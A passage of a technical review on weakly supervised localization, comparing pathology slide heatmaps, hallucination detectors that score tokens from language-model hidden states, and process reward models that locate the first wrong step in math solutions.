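| Maximum of patch scores, selected patch | 0.766 | 0.199 | 0.987 | 0.665 |
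| Maximum of patch scores, the scores themselves | 0.766 | 0.554 | 0.987 | 0.876 |
| Mean of patch scores, the scores themselves | 0.581 | 0.784 | 0.983 | 0.853 |

On CAMELYON16, the model that located tumors best classified slides at close to chance, probably because averaging over thousands of patches hides a small tumor even if the model gives the tumor's patches high scores. On CATCH, the best classifier ranked patches worst. A random ranking would score about as high as the share of patches inside the outlines. That share is probably near 0.2 for CAMELYON16 and 0.65 for CATCH, since rankings almost uncorrelated with the outlines got those scores. The 0.914 on CATCH is therefore less impressive when compared with a random baseline of about 0.65.

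Keshvarikhojasteh concludes that nobody should choose a model by its slide accuracy alone. The results support this, but the two maximum rules scored very low partly because he used only the patches that supplied the maximum, which left the other patches unranked. When he used the same model's patch scores instead, its result on CAMELYON16 rose from 0.199 to 0.554, though it varied widely between training runs. The comparison also leaves out slides without tumors, so it doesn't count false alarms on those slides. These would matter to an editor because they correspond to true sentences flagged in an answer with no false claims.

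Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with AUROC at both levels. They also tested their remedy, which gives the slide's label to the patches with the most attention and trains the attention network to predict that label. They used CAMELYON16 and artificial slides made from real patches of colon tissue.

| Method | CAMELYON16: slides | Patches | Artificial slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 0.905 | 0.717 | 0.997 | 0.338 |
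| CLAM with WENO, an earlier remedy | 0.949 | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.537 |
| CLAM with the remedy of Wu and colleagues | 0.953 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.605 |

CLAM classified the artificial slides almost perfectly but ranked their patches worse than chance. On CAMELYON16, the new remedy improved the slide score by 0.05 and the patch score by 0.22, so measuring only slide scores would miss most of its benefit. These figures are best compared with each other rather than with those in the earlier table, where CLAM had an AUROC of only 0.755 on CAMELYON16 with the same kind of features.

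Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification*, warn that methods with better patch scores often classify slides less accurately. Taking the mean of patch scores has this tradeoff, but the CAMELYON16 results of Wu and colleagues show that a method can improve both.

*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* gives some evidence about localization with a foundation model. Its system, Concept MIL, selects patches by attention, compares each with written descriptions of tissue, and predicts the diagnosis from a weighted sum of the matches. Of the 20 patches it ranked highest on each slide, 87.1% were inside the tumor on CAMELYON16 and 85.3% on a set of prostate slides. Its slide-level AUROC was above 0.9 on both datasets.

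This is a good result for someone who wants to see an example of the tumor. It doesn't show how much of the tumor the system missed, since 20 patches are a tiny part of a slide. The system also relied on a little information beyond slide labels. A pathologist checked sample patches from outlined tumors in the training set to remove descriptions that the foundation model matched to the wrong tissue, such as "fibrous tissue", which it matched to fat cells.

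### The dispute over heatmaps

Researchers often color each patch of a slide by its attention weight and present the resulting heatmap as an explanation of the diagnosis. Such a map can match the tumor without showing what the model relied on, and the reverse is also possible.

Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, argue that attention-based explanations do not faithfully capture how a model makes its predictions. Kapse, Pati and colleagues (2023), in *SI-MIL*, argue that an attention map shows a pathologist which regions the model focused on but not why. SI-MIL trains an attention model together with a simple linear model. The linear model uses measurements, such as the shape and spacing of cell nuclei, from only the 20 patches with the most attention.

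Kapse and colleagues note that many different models can fit the same slide labels about equally well. They train an attention model and a linear model together. This joint training favors an attention model that picks patches the linear model can use. It changed the attention map, while slide accuracy remained competitive with leading methods. Two models can therefore agree on the diagnoses but disagree about which tissue matters, and slide labels alone are not enough to determine which is right.

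Additive pooling was meant to improve on attention maps by making each patch's contribution to the prediction exact. Keshvarikhojasteh tested additive versions of several models. On CAMELYON16, the additive version of ordinary attention pooling raised the patch score from 0.585 to 0.615 when the attention weights were used, but the model's patch outputs scored only 0.485. On CATCH, the patch outputs also matched the outlines less well than the weights did, at 0.825 against 0.904.

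The model may have relied on tissue outside the tumor, in which case the patch outputs showed what it used more accurately than the attention map did. Alternatively, the outputs may have ranked patches poorly. Comparing the highlighted tissue with tumor outlines cannot distinguish these explanations, because it measures only whether that tissue is tumor.

Tissue outside the tumor can also be useful evidence. Wu and colleagues describe a breast cancer case whose tumor cells lacked estrogen receptors. CLAM's attention was concentrated on the tumor cells, but it predicted the wrong receptor status. LadderMIL predicted the status correctly, and its attention also covered the surrounding connective tissue and inflammatory cells. This is only one case, but it shows that a model can attend to the expected region and still make the wrong prediction.

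### Deleting the highlighted parts

Researchers can test what a model relied on by removing or restoring parts of the image. In a deletion test, they remove patches one by one, starting with those the map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly. In an insertion test, they start with an empty image and restore the most important patches first, and confidence should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

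Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on a model that classifies breast MRI scans. Like the models for pathology slides, it uses attention to combine many image patches. The researchers measured average confidence during deletion, where lower is better.

The results depended heavily on how patches were removed. When patches were painted black, the best map scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355, so the maps seemed nearly worthless. When patches were instead blocked inside the model's attention calculation, the best maps scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. The model had not been trained on images with black patches, which is probably why its confidence fell whichever patches were painted over.

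With blocking, a map of the model's last attention layer scored 0.407. It therefore contained information about what the model used, but less than the best maps, which Poolpol and colleagues computed separately for each diagnosis. Those maps lost their advantage when they were averaged over all the diagnoses. Grad-CAM, one of the two best, worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Attention maps may therefore be weak largely because they don't show which diagnosis a patch supports. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the methods might rank differently for a better model.

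A deletion test for text would remove one claim at a time and check whether the detector's score for the answer falls. As with the black patches, the removal itself could change the score. For example, removing the first sentence of a biography can leave "she" without a name, and the score may then change because the text reads oddly. Even a perfect deletion test would show only which claim the detector relied on, and that claim may be true.

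### Do heatmaps help experts anyway?

A map that is wrong about the model's reasoning could still guide an expert to the right tissue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) takes roughly this position. It recommends using attention maps for a quick look, then confirming the findings with finer methods or expert annotations. Pathologists reviewed the maps in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) and found them consistent with tumor regions, but the paper presents this as qualitative evidence, not as a check of exact locations.

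Poolpol and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful. The figures for Concept MIL suggest that a pathologist would usually find tumor in most of the 20 highlighted patches. But an expert's approval is weaker evidence than a measured gain in speed or accuracy, and a convincing map could make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

Rough maps can be justified because experts can check them easily. A pathologist can often tell by looking whether a highlighted patch is tumor, so a few false alarms do little harm. Missed tumor matters more if the pathologist assumes the rest of the slide is safe. Maps are therefore easier to justify for choosing where to look first than for deciding when to stop looking.

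### How claims differ from patches

Tumor tissue looks different from healthy tissue, and similar tumors appear in many patients. A network can learn these differences during pretraining, without any diagnoses, which helps explain why GigaPath's features improved CLAM so much. But whether Kolbe retired in 1946 depends on facts outside the answer, so a network that has only the wording has no comparable pattern to detect.

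Slides also supply better negative examples than answers do, because most healthy tissue on a cancer patient's slide resembles tissue on cancer-free slides, while few true sentences recur across answers. But inflamed tissue around a tumor may be rare on cancer-free slides, so a model could learn to treat it as tumor.

Some pathology tasks are closer to fact-checking. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in the analysis of histopathology images of gliomas* reports that human observers cannot accurately predict molecular markers or survival from routine slides. Sharma, Liu and Rantalainen (2025) note in *A method for spatial interpretation of weakly supervised deep learning models* that labels such as patient outcome or response to treatment exist only for the whole slide. In those tasks, an expert cannot confirm a highlighted patch by looking at it. A claim in text is easier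 to check, because someone with the right source can usually establish whether it is true.

Checking a claim takes longer than looking at a patch, so each false alarm wastes more of an editor's time than a pathologist's. One clearly cancerous patch can be enough to show that a slide contains cancer, but an editor who finds one false claim must still find all the others before publishing the answer.

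## Detecting false answers from a language model's internal states

The wording of a sentence rarely reveals whether it is true, so a detector needs other evidence. One possible source is the hidden states of the language model that wrote the sentence. These are the numbers the model computes at each token, and they can reflect whether it was recalling a fact or guessing. Several detectors now learn from these states using only answer-level labels, following older work that trained models to judge sentences using labels on whole documents.

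### From reviews and news articles to single sentences

Online reviews were a natural place to start because they come with star ratings for the whole text. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (Angelidis and Lapata, 2017) describes a 2015 method by Kotzias and colleagues that averages the predicted sentiment of the sentences and pushes similar sentences toward similar labels. Angelidis and Lapata use a weighted average instead. Their model classifies each sentence or clause from its own words and sets the weights with a recurrent network that also reads the neighboring segments. This form of conjunctive pooling, in which context affects only the weights, worked best in Jang and Kwon's later test on web traffic.

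Angelidis and Lapata give the example of a two-star restaurant review that praises the burger and the milkshake but complains about the drive-through. A model that judges segments can separate the praise from the complaints. They report that their model did this better than more conventional networks, and that people found summaries built from clauses more informative than those built from sentences. Sentiment is a favorable case, though, because "the drive-thru was horrible" is negative in any review.

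False claims are harder to locate in news articles. In *WSDMS*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a model on articles labeled only as fake or true, then tested whether it could pick out the misinforming sentences. The model links each sentence to similar Twitter discussions of the article and uses both to estimate how likely the sentence is to be misinforming. For example, one article claimed that NASA would pay volunteers $100,000 to stay in bed for 60 days, and Twitter users gave the correct sum and duration.

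The article's score is a weighted average of its sentence scores. Yang and colleagues preferred this to the standard assumption, under which one wrongly flagged sentence would cause a true article to be classified as false. Three annotators marked the misinforming sentences in the test articles, which averaged 27 to 30 sentences. F1 again combines precision and recall.

| Test set | Training articles | F1 for articles | F1 for sentences |
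|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 1,056 | 0.943 | 0.655 |
| GossipCop (entertainment) | 21,913 | 0.870 | 0.646 |
| BuzzNews (mixed topics) | 406 | 0.853 | 0.598 |

The model was much worse at judging sentences than articles, with an accuracy of only 64% to 66% on sentences. Two thirds of the test articles were true, so if true articles contain no misinforming sentences, a model that flagged nothing would have been right about as often. That model would have missed every false sentence, but the comparison suggests that the real model raised many false alarms.

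Article labels were useful because they were plentiful. Other models trained on marked sentences from about 147 PolitiFact articles reached an F1 of at most 0.584. The new model scored 0.527 when trained on only the article labels for the same set, but it scored higher than the other models when trained on the labels for all 1,056 training articles.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the output helps people judge articles. Six users judged 120 PolitiFact articles, some with the Twitter posts alone and some with the flagged sentences and linked discussions. The flagged sentences raised the users' F1 from 0.784 to 0.958 and cut the time per article from ten seconds to three. Three seconds is too short to check a 30-sentence article, so the users probably treated the presence of flagged sentences as a verdict on the whole article. Their F1 was also close to the model's article-level score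 of 0.943. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the flags pointed to the right sentences.

### How HaMI scores tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, detect false answers using the language model's hidden states instead of outside discussions. Their method, HaMI, treats an answer as a bag and the hidden state at each token as an instance. Earlier detectors usually use the hidden state at one fixed position, such as the last token, although the false words could be anywhere in the answer.

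Suppose someone asks who designed the Arlen viaduct, and a language model replies in ten tokens that Ines Kolbe designed it, which is false. Training then works as follows:

1. Record the hidden state at each of the ten tokens, from a single layer of the language model. Niu and colleagues choose the layer that works best on separate validation questions, usually one near the middle.
2. Pass each state through a small two-layer network, which returns a score between 0 and 1.
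3. Average the k highest scores, where k is a tenth of the number of tokens, rounded down, plus one. Ten tokens give k = 2. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.7, the answer scores 0.8.
4. Do the same for a true answer to another question. Suppose that its top scores average 0.3.
5. Compute the loss, which is 1 minus the false answer's score plus the true answer's score. Here it is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5.
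6. Add a smoothness penalty, the squared difference between the scores of neighboring tokens, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

With top-k pooling, the loss raises the scores of the most suspicious tokens in false answers and lowers the scores of the most suspicious tokens in true answers. This relies on the standard multiple-instance learning assumption that a false answer contains at least one false claim and a true answer contains none.

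The smoothness penalty makes sense because neighboring states are similar, but it blurs the location of an error. If the penalties are summed over the answer, a single token scored 0.9 between neighbors scored 0.1 adds 1.28 to the loss. A score that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and falls back in steps of 0.2 adds only 0.32. Training therefore favors scores that rise and fall gradually over several tokens, rather than a high score on the false word alone.

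HaMI can also multiply each hidden state h by a measure of the language model's confidence before scoring it:

h′ = (1 + λP) · h.

Niu and colleagues set λ to 1 and tried three versions of P. The first is the probability the language model gave to each token. The second is the perplexity of the whole answer, which reflects how improbable its tokens were on average. For the third, the language model answers the same question several times, and P is the share of answers that agree in meaning with the one being tested. If five of six answers name Kolbe, P is 0.83 and they multiply every state in those five answers by 1.83.

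Fujikawa and Sato analyzed why agreement helps. In trained detectors, a larger multiplier lowers the falsehood score, and true answers tend to get larger multipliers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, P averaged 0.93 for true answers and 0.45 for false ones.

### What the gains came from

Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on four sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD (based on Wikipedia), Natural Questions (from Google searches) and BioASQ (biomedical). Two Llama models and a Mistral model answered the questions without reference material. The researchers trained each detector on about 2,000 questions and tested it on about 400. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. It then rechecked each answer it had labeled false, and the researchers discarded the answer if its label changed.

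The table shows AUROC for the two smaller models.

| Detector | Llama 8B: TriviaQA | SQuAD | Mistral 12B: TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| Last token only | 0.890 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.825 |
| HaMI without weighting | 0.854 | 0.783 | 0.883 | 0.813 |
| HaMI with token probability | 0.856 | 0.782 | 0.884 | 0.825 |
| HaMI with perplexity | 0.871 | 0.787 | 0.897 | 0.831 |
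| HaMI with agreement between samples | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

The full version of HaMI scored 0.007 to 0.030 higher in AUROC than the detector that used only the last token. The single-token detectors probably used the agreement weighting too, since the last-token detector easily beat unweighted HaMI on Llama's answers. These small gaps are therefore the best estimate of how much choosing tokens helps. Fujikawa and Sato put the standard error of such AUROC scores at 0.007 to 0.016 on larger test sets, so the smallest gap could be noise, although comparing detectors on the same questions cancels some of that noise.

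Weighting helped more with Llama, adding 0.043 on both question sets. Most of that gain came from sampling several answers, since perplexity, which needs only one, added 0.017 and 0.004. With Mistral, the gain was smaller, and perplexity alone achieved most of it.

Agreement and perplexity each give one number for the whole answer, so they multiply every token's state by the same factor. They help show whether the answer is false, but not which token makes it false. Token probability varies between tokens, but it helped least.

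Fujikawa and Sato found a similar result when they reran HaMI. Unweighted HaMI had an average AUROC of 0.858 across three language models and four question sets, compared with 0.854 and 0.856 for two detectors that read only the last token. Sampling raised HaMI's AUROC to 0.885 but made the whole process, including writing the answer, take 7 to 34 times as long.

Sampling also helped when the subject changed. When Fujikawa and Sato trained HaMI on three question sets and tested it on the fourth, it lost an average of 4.6 points of AUROC without the agreement weighting and 1.9 with it. Unlike the learned token scores, agreement does not depend on the subjects in the training data, because it comes from fresh samples for each test question.

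Label quality is probably a smaller concern. Fujikawa and Sato used GPT-5 mini as their grader and compared its labels with human labels on another set of questions. It missed only 0.5% of the incorrect answers but marked 8.5% of the correct ones as false. Under the standard assumption, marking a correct answer as false is the less harmful mistake.

None of these results measure localization. The answers averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens in the four cases shown in the table. Answers that short usually make only one claim that could be false, so there is usually no need to separate a false claim from true ones. Niu and colleagues illustrate the token scores with one false answer and one true answer. The highest scores in both fall on or near the words that answer the question, but they did not count how often this happens.

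### Why blame can land late

A token's hidden state reflects that token and the text before it, so a false word can affect every later state but no earlier one. This helps explain why detection from the last token's state alone works so well on short answers. Niu and colleagues suggest that this state can capture the full meaning of the answer, while the first token's state can't reflect the text that follows.

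In a longer answer, the same property can make HaMI flag the wrong claim. In the Kolbe biography, the false viaduct claim comes just before the true claim that she retired in 1946. When the language model writes "1946", its internal state may still carry a trace of its guess about the viaduct. If that trace is easier to detect at "1946" than at "viaduct", HaMI will give "1946" the highest score. It will still classify the biography correctly, but an editor who follows the score will check the retirement date instead of the viaduct claim.

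Clean answers correct many other cases of misplaced blame, but not this one. In answer 4, no false claim comes before the retirement claim, so the state at "1946" has no trace of a wrong guess and gets a low score anyway. A network that detects "something earlier was false" therefore fits every training label.

A detector trained on response-level labels can give a high score to true words that follow a false claim. The consistency theorem by Jia and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes that harmless instances also appear in clean answers. A state that carries a trace of an earlier falsehood never appears in a clean answer, so training favors a high score for it.

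A detector can also flag a token before the false words, because a language model chooses each word using the state just before it. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* that a detector could in principle use this to warn of a false statement before the words appear, but they do not claim to have done so. They trained five kinds of detector on hidden states from an older Llama model, using another language model to label each answer as a whole. Detectors that combined information across tokens and layers did best, but combining it would make it harder to tell which token was responsible, as it did for TransMIL on handwritten digits.

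When the score peaks after the error, one possible remedy is to look for the token where the score first rises. HaMI's smoothness penalty makes that token harder to identify because it favors a gradual rise. Niu and colleagues do not report how far the peak tends to be from the error.

### Answers of several hundred words

Fujikawa and Sato tested HaMI and other detectors on LongFact++, whose answers have a median length of about 740 tokens. They trained on 1,000 answers from each of two Llama models and tested on 1,500. A typical answer has 13 or 14 checked names, dates and other entities, so one false entity falls below the 10% threshold for unsupported entities and the answer counts as clean.

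| Detector | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only (SAPLMA) | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI without weighting | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| HaMI with agreement between samples | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Mean of token features | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of each token feature | 0.783 | 0.739 |
| Log-sum-exp of token scores | 0.784 | 0.752 |

Detectors that read many tokens did clearly better than those that read only the last one, so the final state does not summarize a long answer as well as a short one. But every detector did much worse on long answers than on short questions. HaMI's AUROC was 0.711, which means that, given a clean answer and a false one, it rates the clean one as more likely to be false 29% of the time.

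Agreement between samples no longer helped, probably because two answers of several hundred words almost never mean exactly the same thing, so nearly every answer gets the same low agreement score.

HaMI's choice of k may also explain part of its weakness. It sets k to a tenth of the answer's tokens, which is about 74 for a 740-token answer. If an answer of that length contained two false entities of five tokens each, and HaMI scored those ten tokens 1 and the rest 0, the answer score would be only about 0.14. Training would then raise the scores of about 64 tokens outside the false entities. This problem hardly arises on short answers, because k is usually one or two.

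Fujikawa and Sato's own detector, the "maximum of each token feature" in the table, avoids choosing k. It turns each hidden state hᵢ into 256 features and keeps the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer:

uᵢ = ReLU(Wᵀhᵢ), vⱼ = max uᵢⱼ over all tokens i, z = wᵀv.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and z determines the answer's score. Different tokens can supply different features, so the detector can combine weak signs from several tokens. On short questions, the detector matched HaMI with sampling (average AUROC of 0.888, against 0.885 for HaMI) and added almost no time.

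This design does not score individual tokens. One could credit each feature's contribution, wⱼvⱼ, to the token that supplied the maximum, but this would show only which tokens the detector used. Late blame would still be possible because the features come from the same hidden states.

Log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth compromise between the mean and the maximum, had the highest AUROC for both language models. It scores each token, so a method can classify long answers well and still produce token scores. Researchers could use the entity labels in LongFact++ to check whether those scores identify the false entities, but Fujikawa and Sato leave token-level localization to future work.

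Other detectors also focus on whole answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds trainable inputs to a simple detector of hidden states, and *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compresses the states of all tokens into a fixed-size summary.

### Passages that are guaranteed to drive the decision

Another approach is to select a few passages and base the decision on them alone. Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, do this for documents of up to nearly a million tokens. They cut a document into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and encode each one separately with the language model RoBERTa. In its main version, the method then makes two passes:

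1. Score every excerpt for every class, such as "left", "center" and "right", and keep only the highest-scoring excerpts for each class. This pass stores nothing for training.
2. Run the model again on the selected excerpts, predict the document's label from them, and update the model.

The shortcut does not change the gradient, because max pooling passes a gradient only to the highest-scoring excerpts. Memory use depends on the number of selected excerpts, not the length of the document, but computing time still grows with length.

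The model predicts the label using only the excerpts it selects, so deleting all the others would leave the prediction unchanged. Cadigan and colleagues describe this as an explanatory guarantee, but an attention map doesn't provide one. The selected excerpts show what the model used, though it may have selected the wrong ones.

The difference was large in their test on political bias, where they trained a model on labels for whole news sources and then applied it to single articles. Macro-F1, the average F1 over the three classes, was 0.87 for sources but 0.39 for articles. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the classes were equally common. On a scale where "left" and "right" are two steps apart, the average error for articles was 0.69, against 0.27 for a system trained on article labels. Always answering "center" would give an error of 0.67 if the classes were equally common.

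The model did better on passages that might need a trigger warning, for example because of violence or racism. After training on labels for whole stories, it was right about 70.9% of the time on single passages, compared with 74.7% for the general-purpose language model Mixtral. Cadigan and colleagues did not check whether the stories containing those passages were also in the training data.

The two tasks differ in how well the document's label fits its parts. A violent passage is violent in any story, and one can be enough to justify a warning. A left-leaning newspaper prints many neutral articles, so its label describes only an overall tendency. False claims are like violent passages in that one is enough to make an answer false, but they are much harder to recognize from the text.

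Encoding excerpts separately prevents one kind of late blame that HaMI does not, because a falsehood in one excerpt cannot affect the score of another unless the two overlap. But a 256-token excerpt covers about a third of a typical LongFact++ answer, which leaves an editor with many claims to check. Shorter excerpts would narrow the search but cut off more of the context that some claims need.

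## Finding the first wrong step in mathematical reasoning

Mathematics provides the most direct test of whether a model can learn to locate errors from outcome labels, which record only whether a solution's final answer is correct. A computer can easily produce these labels by comparing each final answer with a reference answer. Experts have also marked the first wrong step in thousands of solutions. Researchers can therefore train a model on outcome labels alone and then check its predictions of the first wrong step against the experts' marks.

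A detector that reads hidden states may flag a true claim because something before it was false. This late blame is also less of a problem in a derivation than in a biography. A step that uses an earlier wrong value is part of the same mistake, so flagging it is reasonable. The important step is the one where the score first rises.

### What ProcessBench measures

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 Qwen and Llama models. The problems come from four sets of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Here, a solution is "flawed" if any step is wrong and "clean" if none is, regardless of its final answer.

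In one problem, the goal is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to get cos(−28°). The next step correctly rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°. Whether to label that step right or wrong is debatable because it follows from the error, so the benchmark only requires identifying the first error.

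The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. Three of them checked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8%. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the most disputed cases, and some of its marks may still be wrong.

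A model must name the first wrong step or state that there is none. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and c the share of clean solutions in which it flags nothing. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

A model that never flags anything scores 0, because a is 0. On an eight-step solution, a model that guessed at random among the nine possible replies would score about 11%. A flag one step late counts the same as no flag, though an editor might still find the error by reading back from the late flag.

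### Three ways to assign blame

*ImplicitPRM* spreads blame evenly. It trains a copy of a language model and compares the copy with the original. The reward for step t is

rₜ = β log(π(sₜ) / π₀(sₜ)),

where π is the probability the trained copy gives to the step, π₀ is the probability the original gives to it, and β is a constant. The solution's score is the sum of these rewards, and training fits that sum to the outcome label. Raising any reward by a small amount changes the sum equally, so every step gets the same push. If five right steps precede one wrong one, all six get pushed toward "wrong". As with mean pooling, only other solutions can correct this.

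*Math-Shepherd* and *OmegaPRM* label the steps of a solution by sampling continuations. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often these attempts reach the reference answer. *Math-Shepherd* gives every step a yes-or-no label. *OmegaPRM* uses a tree search to choose which steps to explore and gives them graded labels.

Such a label measures the chance of reaching the correct answer after a step, so it can be wrong about whether the step itself is right. Suppose a right step on a hard problem leads to the correct answer in 10% of continuations. With eight continuations, there is a 43% chance that all fail and the step looks wrong. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations, so they may not suit solutions by other models.

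Jia and colleagues instead use the standard assumption that a solution is flawed if and only if at least one step is wrong. Their method combines the scores with softmax-weighted-sum pooling and needs no continuations.

### Why the instances are prefixes

In the cosine example, the step after the error has no clear label, but every prefix does. The first two prefixes contain no error, and every prefix that includes the third step contains one. Jia and colleagues therefore use prefixes as instances. Their model takes the hidden state at the end of each step and estimates the probability that the prefix contains an error. It predicts that the first wrong step is the first one where this probability exceeds 0.5.

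The same approach could find the first false claim in a biography but not the second, because every later prefix already contains a false claim. To find the second, an editor would have to correct the first and run the model again.

Prefixes also create a shortcut. The last prefix contains the whole solution, including the final answer, so a model can classify every solution correctly using that prefix alone.

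This shortcut appeared in an early experiment by Jia and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with max pooling and examined 1,024 solutions with wrong answers. The average score stayed near zero until the final step, where it rose sharply. This makes sense because once the last prefix scores highest in a flawed solution, max pooling doesn't raise the earlier scores, but it does lower an early false alarm in a solution without errors.

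The model's F1 on the MATH problems rose and then collapsed. Stopping training early might have prevented the collapse, but someone would need step-level labels to know when to stop.

Softmax-weighted-sum pooling gives every prefix some weight, which discourages the shortcut to a degree that depends on the temperature. For a ten-step solution whose first error is in step 3, the table shows the pooled score, which should be close to 1.

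| Scores for the ten prefixes | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0 for two prefixes, then 1 for eight | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut: 0 for nine prefixes, then 1 for the last | 0.23 | 0.94 |

The shortcut leaves a large loss at temperature 1, so training pushes the earlier scores up, but it leaves only a small loss at temperature 0.2. However, as in the Kolbe biography, the higher temperature also encourages false blame, because giving all ten prefixes a score of 1 would raise the pooled score from 0.92 to 1.

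The consistency theorem for this pooling rule requires that clean instances not appear too rarely in clean bags. For prefixes, this means that correct prefixes must lead to clean solutions often enough. If the model that wrote the training solutions succeeds from some correct prefix only 5% of the time, the constant M must be at least 19. If it never succeeds, the condition fails. The weakest-link method avoids sampling continuations, but it still has trouble with problems that the model rarely solves.

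### Results with final answers as the only labels

For their main experiment, Jia and colleagues used about 445,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset. They discarded its step labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as percentages. PQM, the closest competitor, learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is, which here comes from sampled continuations.

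| Method | GSM8K: first errors found | GSM8K: clean solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: clean solutions passed | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | 51.2 | 40.4 | 24.1 | 26.1 | 32.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 42.5 | 97.4 | 4.2 | 91.3 | 27.8 |
| OmegaPRM | 41.1 | 49.2 | 11.5 | 46.1 | 30.8 |
| PQM | 39.1 | 96.4 | 14.8 | 71.4 | 38.1 |
| Weakest link | 51.2 | 91.7 | 11.3 | 84.6 | 40.2 |

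The weakest-link method had the highest average, and its lead was larger with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where it averaged 37.6 and ImplicitPRM averaged 30.9. But its lead with the 7B model came from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH, its F1 was 19.9, below ImplicitPRM's 25.1 and PQM's 24.5.

On those problems, the model found only 11.3% of first errors. Random guessing would do about as well on flawed solutions, but it would pass far fewer clean ones. Since the model passed 84.6% of clean solutions, it probably missed many errors by flagging nothing, so a pass is weak evidence that a solution is correct.

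A different cut-off might have helped. Jia and colleagues left their own cut-off at 0.5 but tuned the cut-offs for ImplicitPRM, OmegaPRM and PQM on the MATH problems. The smaller Llama model found 20.7% of first errors on Omni-MATH and accepted 50.6% of error-free solutions, for a better F1 of 29.4. The better score may reflect where the cut-off fell as much as any difference in ability.

Jia and colleagues also used the models to pick the best of 8, 32 or 64 solutions to the same problem, which requires judging only whole solutions. The weakest-link model picked a right answer 55.2% of the time on average, against 53.8% for Math-Shepherd, 52.0% for PQM and 50.2% for a simple majority vote. Math-Shepherd was better than PQM at choosing solutions, even though its F1 for locating errors was ten points lower. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes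 that the two tasks measure different properties and that researchers should report both.

### Where step labels still come in

The main experiment used some step labels to choose the temperature, though none in training. Jia and colleagues tried 20 temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 and chose 1.0, which gave the best F1 on ProcessBench's MATH problems. They explain that training data with only outcome labels cannot show which temperature locates errors best. The MATH result is therefore not an independent test, but the other three results are.

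Higher temperatures lowered the F1 on GSM8K and raised it on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, so no single value suited both easy and hard problems. The theorem's proof requires a temperature below 1, so the method's success in practice may come more from preventing the shortcut through the last prefix.

The thousand marked solutions are few compared with the 445,000 training solutions, but anyone applying the method to biographies would still have to get some false claims marked or guess the temperature.

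The method's best scores depend on step labels in another way. To compare pooling rules, Jia and colleagues used PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the first wrong step. They used these marks to label 30,000 solutions, half as flawed and half as clean, then discarded the marks. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a temperature of 0.2, the method reached an average F1 of 64.3. It beat mean, attention and conjunctive pooling and came close to a model trained on the marks.

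This is encouraging for settings where a careful grader reads a whole answer and records one verdict. But the labels came from people who had inspected the steps, and checking only final answers would have produced different labels. Better labels alone can't explain the improvement from 40.2 to 64.3, since the language model, the solutions and the temperature also changed. Jia and colleagues also found the best temperature by comparing scores on ProcessBench itself.

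Another possible complication is that many of the training solutions stop at the first wrong step. According to Zheng and colleagues, all the solutions in one part of PRM800K's test set do. In a flawed solution that stops there, only the last prefix is positive, and the answer label is also the correct label for that prefix. The shortcut that ruined max pooling would then give the right scores. But Jia and colleagues describe labeling all steps from the first error onward as wrong, so at least some solutions may continue past it.

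The same issue affects their test beyond mathematics. They used about 84,000 solutions to questions in 14 subjects, including law, physics and psychology. The weakest-link method reached an F1 of 46.0 on the held-out part, against 49.5 for a model trained on step labels. It found 75.6% of first errors but accepted only 33.1% of error-free solutions.

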